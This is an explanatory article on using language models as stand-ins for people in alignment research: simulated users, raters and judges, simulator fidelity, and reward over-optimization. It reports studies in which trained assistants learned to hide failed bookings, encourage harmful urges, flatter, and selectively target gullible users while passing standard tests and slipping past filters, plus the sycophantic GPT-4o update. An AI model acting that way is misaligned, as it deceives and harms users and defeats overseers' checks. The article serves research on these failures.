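# Using language models to stand in for humans in alignment training experiments

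## What it means for a language model to stand in for a person

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Besides answering questions, it can ask them, grade answers, and judge whether an answer was false or harmful. Researchers now use language models for all of these jobs, which they once recruited people to do. The practice is common in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human goals and values. Much of the research in that field depends on how people react to a machine, including what they reward, what they come to believe, and whether they notice a deception. Whether a language model can stand in for a person depends on the job and on what the researcher wants to conclude.

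### How human feedback trains a model

An assistant starts out as a model trained to predict text from a large body of writing, and it will reproduce the bad parts of that writing along with the good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to shape it further. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the procedure into four steps. First, human annotators rank several answers to the same prompt. The developer then combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote. Next, a second model, the *reward model*, learns from the combined rankings to score any answer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model, the *policy*, to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can repeat the cycle with new answers from the adjusted policy.

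The reward model is usually based on the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A's score is higher by 2. Training fits the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. After that, the annotators' opinions affect the policy only through these scores, which include mistakes.

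Some variants skip the reward model and train directly on rankings, or on ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Large developers mix several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and notes that the relative weights shape the resulting behavior.

People enter this loop in three places, and a language model can replace them in each. A *simulated user* is a model prompted or trained to write the request and follow-ups a person would type, and sometimes to rate the reply as well. A *simulated rater* ranks or scores the answers. A *simulated judge* decides whether an answer is correct or a behavior is harmful, either to filter the training data or to measure what the training produced.

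Rater and judge are easy to confuse, since the same model can serve as either with a slightly different prompt. A judge can be mistaken, because it assesses whether an answer is correct, and the answer to a sum, for example, is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of it. A rater's approval is only a fact about the rater, so an answer that every rater approves of can still be false.

What is lost by replacing human raters with a model depends on why the developer used people. Coyne separates three reasons. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and a model that follows the designers' written policy could plausibly do that well. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community finds offensive. A model in this role has to track the facts or the community's views, and someone has to check that it does. Or annotators may have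 authority, as a representative sample of the public with some standing to settle how the system behaves. A model might predict how such a sample would vote, but it is hard to see how it could have the same standing.

### Sycophancy, manipulation and feedback gaming

Alignment researchers worry about what a policy learns when people approve of responses that don't benefit them. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. The simplest case is a chatbot that accepts a user's claim that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes such agreement from praise of the user, and counts it only where the model gives the right answer under a neutral prompt, which excludes errors due to ignorance. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues,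 2025) adds a subtler kind, in which a user confesses that they may have done something wrong and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them. This reply is sycophantic even though it contradicts the user's stated belief.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines *manipulation* as influence that circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers facts and reasons that the person can examine. For example, a savings chatbot is using rational persuasion when it sets out interest rates and fees, but it is manipulating a hesitant customer if it falsely says the offer ends tonight.

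*Feedback gaming* means getting approval by influencing or deceiving whoever gives it, instead of by serving them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a booking assistant that was trained on the approval of simulated users and learned to report failed bookings as successful. The simulated users could not see the error message, so they gave good ratings.

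Real people's feedback has the same weakness. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies made people more convinced they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it, but participants rated those replies about 9% higher in quality. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The update's training included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its early assessment was that the clicks, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

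A simulated rater that has better judgment than people and marks down flattery might be a good source of training data, but it is useless for studying how human approval goes wrong because it lacks the flaw being studied.

### Why researchers simulate people

The most obvious reason to use a language model in place of human raters is price. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from a strong language model costs under a cent. At those prices, 100,000 labels would cost at least $100,000 from people and less than $1,000 from a model. Speed also matters, because whenever the policy changes, the old ratings describe answers it may no longer give, and the developer needs new ones.

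Simulation also makes experiments easier to repeat. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that recruiting real users for every evaluation is costly and makes comparisons hard to reproduce. A researcher can test two versions of an assistant with the same simulated user and the same opening request, whereas a real person would remember the first conversation during the second.

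Exposing people to a manipulative model also raises ethical concerns. Akbulut and colleagues argue that experimenters cannot defend inducing real harm in participants, so their studies measure low-level harm and end with a debriefing and a comprehension quiz. Cheng and colleagues likewise steered participants towards low-stakes conflicts to limit distress. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, add that simulation spares people contact with undertrained models. These are good reasons to limit people's exposure, but they mean that researchers are most likely to rely on simulation for the most harmful cases, such as a chatbot that encourages a recovering addict to relapse, where they also have the least human data to check it against.

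Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data have low noise and high bias. Collecting more independent labels reduces noise. A hundred times as many labels cut the random error of an average to a tenth. But collecting more labels does not reduce bias, so a larger sample of cheap synthetic labels makes a wrong answer look more certain.

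Developers also use simulated people to train the models they release. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model chooses the better of two answers in light of a written principle. Lambert describes the method as the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in RLHF, and Anthropic uses it for its Claude models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model on tasks in which AI agents dealt with simulated users, while a language model checked the results against a rubric and filtered the data. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model that runs on the user's own device. Its developers generated personas to simulate potential users and linked them into networks of relationships, so that their emails, messages and calendars would be consistent with one another.

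A poor simulator can limit how much an assistant improves in training, as well as undermine a paper's findings. Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant, varying only the simulated user, and had 283 people compare them. Training against a language model told to play a user raised the assistant's scores with that simulated user. With people, the trained assistant won 51% of comparisons against the untrained one, which is no detectable gain. The assistant trained against a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%.

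### Five claims a simulation might support

Suppose a travel company trains a booking assistant on user ratings and studies it with simulated users. It might want to conclude any of the following about its real customers.

- A behavior can arise: training on their ratings can produce an assistant that hides failed bookings.
- It arises this often: one customer in twenty would reward such an assistant.
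- One system is better than another: customers are better off with version A than with version B.
- An effect is this large: flattery raises the share of customers who accept a wrong answer by 20 percentage points.
- It happens by this process: customers accept the wrong answer because flattery stops them from checking it.

A simulator needs the least realism when an experiment aims to show only that a behavior can arise. Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated feedback does not represent real users in every setting, but their argument requires only that some minority of people rate in roughly this way. Such a simulation shows that if users reward hidden failures, training can produce an assistant that hides them. Further simulated training runs cannot establish whether real people reward hidden failures. They also cannot show how common it would be for an assistant to hide failures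 from real customers, since the experimenter decided how many simulated users would reward it.

Counting a behavior does not measure its consequences. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and recorded how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues and how much participants changed their beliefs or actions. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict their success. A study with simulated participants could have counted the cues, but measuring whether they changed people's beliefs or actions required real people.

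A bad simulator can still show which of two systems is better if it errs equally for both. If simulated customers overrate versions A and B by the same margin, the better version still scores higher. But the errors can be unequal without anyone noticing. When Zhou and colleagues instructed a simulated user to excuse the errors of one favored AI agent, the agents' scores and ranks shifted, and none of three existing suites of simulator-quality tests detected the change. They also tried six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator whose rankings of agents agreed best with the reference ranking was not the one that behaved most like the original users, so doing well on one measure is weak evidence of doing well on the other. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) evaluated algorithms that infer a writer's preferred style, once with GPT-4o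 as the writer and once with people. The results differed widely, partly because people settle for text that is good enough.

A language model can get the direction of an effect right and its size wrong. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews a project in which Cui and colleagues repeated 156 published experiments with language models as the participants. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but the effects they reproduced tended to be too large. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A simulator that finds an effect nearly everywhere will agree with most published findings, so its agreement is weak evidence that it simulates people accurately. Models do worse on interactions, which are effects that differ between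 groups or circumstances, as when flattery works better on lonely customers than on others. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites a replication rate for interactions of 46% to 63% for GPT-4.

### Level fidelity and effect fidelity

A simulator has *level fidelity* if it shows a behavior about as often as people do. It has *effect fidelity* if its behavior changes as much as people's does when the conditions change. The two can differ widely, as in this invented example, which gives the number of users out of 100 who accept a wrong answer.

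| | Plain assistant | Flattering assistant | Effect of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Simulator A | 48 | 52 | +4 |
| Simulator B | 70 | 90 | +20 |

Simulator A is never more than 8 points off, and its average across the two assistants matches the human average of 50. But a researcher relying on it would wrongly dismiss flattery as a minor problem. Simulator B is 30 points too high for both assistants, which makes it useless for estimating how many people accept wrong answers, but its estimate of flattery's effect is exactly right.

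The error in the simulated effect equals the simulator's error with the flattering assistant minus its error with the plain one, which is −8 − 8 = −16 for A and 30 − 30 = 0 for B. Hullman and colleagues make the general point that errors averaging zero can bias an estimate if they vary with the thing under study. Simulator B would still underestimate a large enough effect, because it starts so high that an assistant that moved people by 35 points could move it by no more than 30.

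A simulator that matched human levels exactly under both conditions would also get the effect right, but a researcher with human data from both conditions would hardly need the simulator. Researchers usually have data only from ordinary use, and hope that a simulator that matches people well there will also match them under the other condition.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested that hope on an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had responded to messages about climate change. Three small language models predicted each participant's answers from a profile. Compared with simple regression models, their average error was 1.07 times as large on individual answers but 2.10 times as large on the effects of the messages. Li and Ji then chose between prompting methods by how well the predictions fit people who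 had seen no message, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. The method with the best fit, which supplied examples from similar respondents, made the effect estimates worse in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. In the worst case, Claude 3 Haiku's error on the change in people's climate-friendly actions rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Newer and larger models may well do better, though the subtraction applies to them as well. A simulator can also match people on the effects but not on the distribution of responses, as Simulator B does. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports this result for simulated participants in operations-management experiments.

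A language model can simulate an effect accurately through the wrong process. The prompting method that produced the most accurate effects in Li and Ji's study told the models to reason from a psychological theory in which values and beliefs lead to action. Belief in climate change and climate-friendly action had a correlation of 0.11 among the human participants, but 0.75 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers under that prompt. A researcher who used those answers to explain *why* the messages worked would conclude that changing people's beliefs changes their behavior, which the human data barely support. Asking the simulated participants for their reasons would not resolve this because, as Hullman and colleagues note, a language model's account of its own reasoning can leave out inputs that drove its answer.

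## Training on the approval of simulated users

In a 2024 experiment, Williams and colleagues studied what a chatbot would learn if its developer trained it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. They replaced every user with a language model, and the booking assistant they trained learned to report failed bookings as successful. The models are small and dated now, but the researchers' argument still matters, and later work has tested parts of it on people.

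### Four settings and a simulated thumb

The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Williams and colleagues trained it separately in four settings.

| Setting | The simulated user | What earned approval | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes an urge to gamble, drink, steal and so on | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
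| Booking | Wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Replies that mention no error | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political leaning | Agreement with that leaning | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

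Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated roughly 128,000 opening situations. In three of the settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct also rated the replies, so the assistant and its rater started as the same model. For action advice, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini instead because they found Llama's simulated users too unrealistic.

Williams and colleagues instructed the rater to predict the user's rating of the latest reply, from 1 to 10. They then averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the rater gave it. For instance, a rater that gave 60% to an 8 and 40% to a 3 would produce a score of 6. They counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and left out the rest. They used these cutoffs because real users click only occasionally, and the models were very bad at following instructions to give feedback that sparsely.

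Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, so training on these clicks needs a method that doesn't rely on comparing two answers to the same message. Williams and colleagues used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). For each answer, KTO computes r, the logarithm of the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a reference copy of the model. Training aims to increase σ(β(r − z)) for answers with a thumbs-up and σ(β(z − r)) for answers with a thumbs-down, where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends, β sets how quickly it flattens, and z is the model's average drift from the reference copy. This makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely, with diminishing returns as σ flattens.

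After each round of KTO, the updated assistant held new conversations and the simulated users rated them. Training continued until the average rating stopped rising.

Before training, the assistant almost always behaved properly, except in some action-advice conversations. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of stealing medication from work and selling it to pay for tickets. The trained assistant called this a temporary loan and advised keeping a close eye on the inventory. The effect extended beyond one small model, as training also made Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, much more harmful.

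### Why it pays to target a small minority

In the first version of therapy talk, every simulated user rewarded encouragement. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic, so they divided the users into "gameable" ones, who approved of harmful advice, and others, who approved of sound advice. The assistant could see notes on each user's character, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained assistant encouraged harmful behavior in that 2% and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

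Suppose, for illustration, that gameable users reward harmful advice with 0.9 and honest advice with 0.3, while other users reward harmful advice with 0.1 and honest advice with 0.8. Training would then favor giving harmful advice to gameable users and honest advice to everyone else.

| Strategy | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.790 |
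| Always harmful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 |
| Harmful only to gameable users | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.802 |

Giving harmful advice to every user would sharply lower the assistant's average approval, but giving it only to gameable users raises average approval by 0.012 compared with honesty. That gain is the share of users who are gameable multiplied by 0.6, the extra approval a gameable user gives for harmful advice. A smaller share reduces the gain, but it stays positive as long as some users are gameable. A developer tracking average approval would see a slight improvement.

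Training only on the best- and worst-rated conversations could make the incentive stronger than you would expect from the averages. In this example, an honest assistant gets its lowest ratings from gameable users. If the developer pools all conversations and uses the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, gameable users account for 2% of the conversations but 32% of those examples.

The assistant also has to recognize which users to target. With these numbers, harmful advice increases its expected reward only if the chance that the user is gameable exceeds 0.7/1.3, or about 54%. If 2% of users are gameable, a clue has to be about 57 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance to that level. If half are gameable, the clue only has to be about 1.2 times as common.

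This matters for interpreting some follow-up experiments, in which Williams and colleagues removed the notes about gullibility. In one, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The assistant learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible, perhaps because a note that someone is gullible prompts extra care. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the assistant could tell them apart only as the conversation went on. After training, it acted harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. But half the users in these follow-ups were gameable. If a favorite color identifies gameable users perfectly, the assistant should also learn to target them when they are only 2% of users. It is much less clear that it would learn to do so from subtler hints, which real users are more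 likely to give than to come with a note about their gullibility.

### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. The first was to mix ordinary safety-training data into every round. Even when the safety data made up three quarters of the training data, it did little to reduce harmful behavior in therapy conversations.

The second was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but it failed in two ways. In booking, the filter stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The filter let much of this subtler behavior through, even though its instructions explicitly counted hiding errors as deception. In therapy talk and politics, the filter caught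 the harmful conversations and let through much less problematic ones, but the assistant still learned to behave harmfully from these borderline cases.

A developer would not have caught the problem with standard tests. Williams and colleagues gave the trained assistants two published tests of sycophancy, which check whether a model changes its answer or its feedback to suit the user's stated opinion, and one test of toxic language. Training often made no difference to the scores even when every simulated user was gameable, and it made none when only 2% were. Mixing safety data into the training could improve an assistant's scores while leaving its behavior in therapy conversations about as harmful as before.

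The likely reason is that the tests included nobody who resembled a gameable user. An assistant that behaves badly only with certain people will pass any test that leaves those people out. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting conversations like those used in training, but outsiders usually can't do this because only the developer has them.

### How much the prompts decided

Williams and colleagues base their argument on the 2% result and give several reasons to expect that a minority of real users will be gameable. People like to have their views confirmed, they rate replies before seeing the consequences, and they can't see everything a chatbot does. A few may reward bad behavior on purpose.

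The problem is that the simulated users were gameable because their prompts described them that way. In the overspending version of therapy talk, the rater's prompt stated that a gameable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend" and that any other user would like the opposite. In politics, the prompt stated that the user would prefer answers in line with their ideology. The language model mainly turned these stated preferences into numbers.

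In the booking task, the assistant's own instructions also encouraged deception. They said to handle errors gracefully and noted that users would not know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it. The rater's instructions added that the user doesn't like errors. Training clearly had an effect, since the assistant had behaved well under the same instructions before training. But if its instructions had said "always report a failed booking", lying might have been less common, or at least emerged more slowly.

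For the same harm to occur with real people, several things have to be true:

- Some people reward harmful replies.
- The assistant can recognize them.
- Training comes across the replies they reward.
- Their approval outweighs the other signals in the developer's reward.

The experiment is good evidence that training can find the harmful replies, since random sampling from a safety-trained model was enough to produce them. It is partial evidence that an assistant can recognize its targets. It provides no evidence about how many people reward harmful replies. It also provides none about competing reward signals, because approval was the entire reward.

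The settings also differ in how believable they are. The booking result probably needs the fewest assumptions about people, because users don't have to be especially vulnerable to be pleased with a booking they wrongly think has gone through. Therapy talk requires a particular kind of user. Action advice requires the risky choice to turn out well and the user to credit the chatbot for it, a setup that Williams and colleagues themselves call unrealistic.

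Williams and colleagues offer some evidence from real people. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training could lead models to mislead human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks. Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimize for user feedback. This suggests that the optimization may have contributed, but companion apps may also attract more vulnerable users.

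### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 was the closest thing to a field test, though an unintended one. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company first tried to limit the damage by changing the model's system prompt, then began withdrawing the update.

OpenAI's tests failed in much the same way as those in the simulation. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and it had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It also ran a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model, but a trial that measures approval can't show that a model has become too good at winning it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response.

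OpenAI wrote in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Its fuller account a few days later was more cautious about causes. The update had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed. It has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical update that left out the user feedback. Feedback training may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence of it in models that had only learned to predict text, though another researcher could not reproduce this on OpenAI's models.

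The episode makes it much more plausible that real users' approval can push a large commercial model towards sycophancy, even when other reward signals discourage it. It does not confirm the more alarming parts of the simulation, since OpenAI reported no strategic deception and no targeting of a few vulnerable users. An assistant would need memory of past conversations for such targeting, and OpenAI did say that this memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

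### Asking users after they know the outcome

If short-term approval is the problem, one solution is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with simulated customers, then tried the resulting chatbots on people. A customer needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and preferred to pay as little as possible. Only the shop's chatbot could see which of three products had the feature. The customer, played by the larger model Llama-3.1-70B, asked questions, decided what to buy, and said which of two shops' chatbots had given better service.

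This setup has an advantage over therapy talk because the researchers could calculate how well the customer had done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature scored −1. If the product had the feature, the score was the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

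When the simulated customers gave feedback right after deciding, training raised their satisfaction while their results got worse. One chatbot, based on Llama-2-7B, reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average score fell to −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Liang and colleagues then made one change, so that customers gave feedback only after finding out whether the purchased product met the requirement. Satisfaction after this training was only 0.41, but the customers' average score rose to 0.18.

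This happens because an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the chatbot has just shaped those expectations. Its claims can't change whether the television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on the error that remains when feedback is given after N steps. If the weight of a consequence is multiplied by γ for each step into the future, the estimated difference between two outcomes is off by at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9, that is 9 times the range for immediate feedback and about 0.05 times the range after 50 steps. The proof covers only consequences that the evaluator sees, not those that a simulation leaves out.

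The simulated customers learned about the product they had bought but not about the alternatives, and the chatbots exploited this gap. In one conversation, a chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $950 dishwasher as the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had the required racks.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on hindsight feedback.

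| Average result with people | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A chatbot that had learned to mislead simulated customers also misled real ones, and training on simulated customers' hindsight feedback produced a chatbot that served real people better. This is stronger evidence than Williams and colleagues could offer, though the stakes were low. Participants shopped for products they had been told to want and could ask only questions from a short menu.

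The study is weaker evidence that training on real people's approval would have *created* the misleading chatbot. Before learning the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, and the difference of 0.05 is well within what chance would produce with about 100 people in each group. Their failure to penalize deception is a problem, but they didn't detectably reward it either.

Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customers with people. In ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each, the simulator chose the same shop as the majority every time, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and a simulator that agreed with the majority three times in four would still match it in all ten about once in 18 attempts. Majority votes also leave out the choices of the people on whom Williams and colleagues' argument depends. If 2% of customers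 rewarded deception, a simulator could match every majority while mispredicting all of them.

### When simulated users help real ones

Training with simulated users can also make an assistant more useful. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) wanted an assistant to ask about vague requests before answering them. A clarifying question may look unhelpful on its own, because its value appears only later in the conversation. So they had GPT-4o-mini play the user for a few more turns after each possible reply, and scored the resulting conversation. The score combined task success, a penalty for length, and a language model's rating of how engaging the assistant was.

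Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with an assistant. Those who used the trained version were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original Llama-3.1-8B. One person complained that the original "just agreed with me on pretty much everything."

Here the simulated user mostly supplied the next message, and its approval was not the reward. Part of the score came from checks against a known goal, such as whether code passed its tests or how closely a document matched the intended one. It is harder to earn points on these checks by pleasing the user, which may be why the training helped.

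Suh and colleagues ran a similar writing study but found that training an assistant against a model told to play a user had no detectable benefit for people. The two projects differed in the assistant, the simulator and the reward, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Suh and colleagues' reward came entirely from language models that graded whole conversations, with no separate check of task success.

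They also tested whether a second simulator could have revealed the problem without a human study. Against the role-playing simulator it had trained with, the assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, close to the 88.7 scored by an assistant trained against a simulator that had learned from real users' messages. The gap appeared when both were tested against the simulator based on real messages, where the first assistant scored 72.9 and the second 82.5.

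This check requires few resources and ranked the two assistants in the same order as people did. But the untrained assistant scored only 60.9 on the same test, so role-play training still appeared to add 12 points, although the human study had detected no improvement. The same language models graded this test and supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to give responses that these models score highly.

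## Simulated raters and reward over-optimization

Training can raise an assistant's score without making it detectably better for people, as in Suh and colleagues' study. With enough training, quality can even fall while the score keeps rising, which is called *over-optimization*. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes this as the recurring pattern in RLHF training runs. The reward keeps rising, but results on other evaluations peak and then decline as the policy learns tricks, such as writing long, confident answers that are no more helpful.

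To find the peak, researchers need people to rate the policy at many points in training. Most projects can't afford that many human labels, so much of the research on over-optimization relies on simulated raters.

### A reward model in the role of the human

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true measure of answer quality. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score, which they did not use in the optimization.

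They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, as in ordinary RLHF. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the optimized policy's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its original one. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

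| Method | Gain in gold score | Peak at | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | d = α/(2β) | α²/(4β) |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | d = e^(α/β − 1) | βe^(α/β − 1) |

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α reflects how much real improvement the optimization brings, and β how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, best-of-n sampling would peak at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and choosing among more would make the chosen answer worse. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more preference data also helped. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

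Random error in the proxy does not by itself explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed error. An answer that scores s points above average on the proxy will then score, on average, s × V/(V + E) points above average on the gold score, where V is the variance of the gold score and E is the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, the gold score rises on average by half as much as the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to the policy moving towards answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better in the training data, but only up to a length that the policy now exceeds.

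*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train directly on rankings, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies from a different model family. They found that the highest achievable gain grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. In their theory, the distance a policy can usefully move from its starting point, measured in KL divergence, grows with log M, so each tenfold increase in data adds the same amount.

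### What the gold model assumes about people

Unlike human raters, who misclick, get tired, change their minds and disagree with one another, a gold model always gives the same pair the same label, and its preferences stay fixed throughout training. Gao and colleagues also removed uncertainty from the labels by always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, even when the scores were nearly equal. They had tried drawing the labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but this gave noisier results.

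A bigger problem for studying manipulation is that the setup treats the gold model's approval as the truth, so it can reveal a policy that exploits mistakes in the reward model but not one that exploits mistakes in the rater. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant would still learn to hide failed bookings if a reward model predicted its users' ratings perfectly, because the users themselves were wrong. Gao and colleagues give this as the main limitation of their work, since their setup leaves out over-optimization caused by a mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

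The assumption that raters are consistent is easier to relax. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. The gains still grew in much the same way, although the formula fitted slightly less well (for the smallest proxy, R² fell from 0.99 to 0.95). But a Bradley–Terry rater errs most often on pairs with similar scores, where a wrong label does the least harm. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

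### AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the same training methods on human labels and on simulated ones. The models are now very old, but few projects have compared the two kinds of labels so directly.

Dubois and colleagues simulated human raters with a pool of 13 annotators, each a language model with its own prompt. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used the older OpenAI model Davinci003. The prompts differed in their format, their worked examples and how many pairs of answers they presented at once. One GPT-4 annotator was told to favor long answers and another to favor short ones. For training, they also replaced half of the labels with coin flips, which reversed a quarter of all labels. A thousand of these simulated labels cost $6, compared with $300 for human ones.

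AlpacaFarm tested its simulator by ranking 11 systems twice. In one ranking, simulated annotators supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, and in the other, people did both. The rank correlation was 0.98, but the systems ranged from a raw language model to GPT-4, which makes a high correlation easy to get. Among the six systems the researchers trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94, which corresponds to swapping one pair of adjacent systems in the ranking.

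The simulator estimated the gain from reinforcement learning more accurately than the win rates themselves. Training raised the policy's win rate against Davinci003 from 37% to 47% in simulation, and from 44% to 55% with human raters. The simulated gain was only one point too small, but the simulated win rates were 7 and 8 points too low. As a result, the trained policy ranked behind Davinci003 in simulation but ahead of it with human raters.

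Dubois and colleagues compared training under different raters. They measured how often each rater agreed with the majority vote of three people. They also measured each rater's variability, meaning how often a single label differed from the majority of three others from the same source.

| Source of labels | Agreement with human majority | Variability | Over-optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 0.35 | Yes |
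| One GPT-4 prompt | About 65% | 0.10 | No |
| Pool of 13 | 65% | 0.26 | No |
| Pool of 13 with a quarter of labels reversed | About 58% | 0.43 | Yes |

(The 58% follows from reversing a quarter of labels that agree 65% of the time.)

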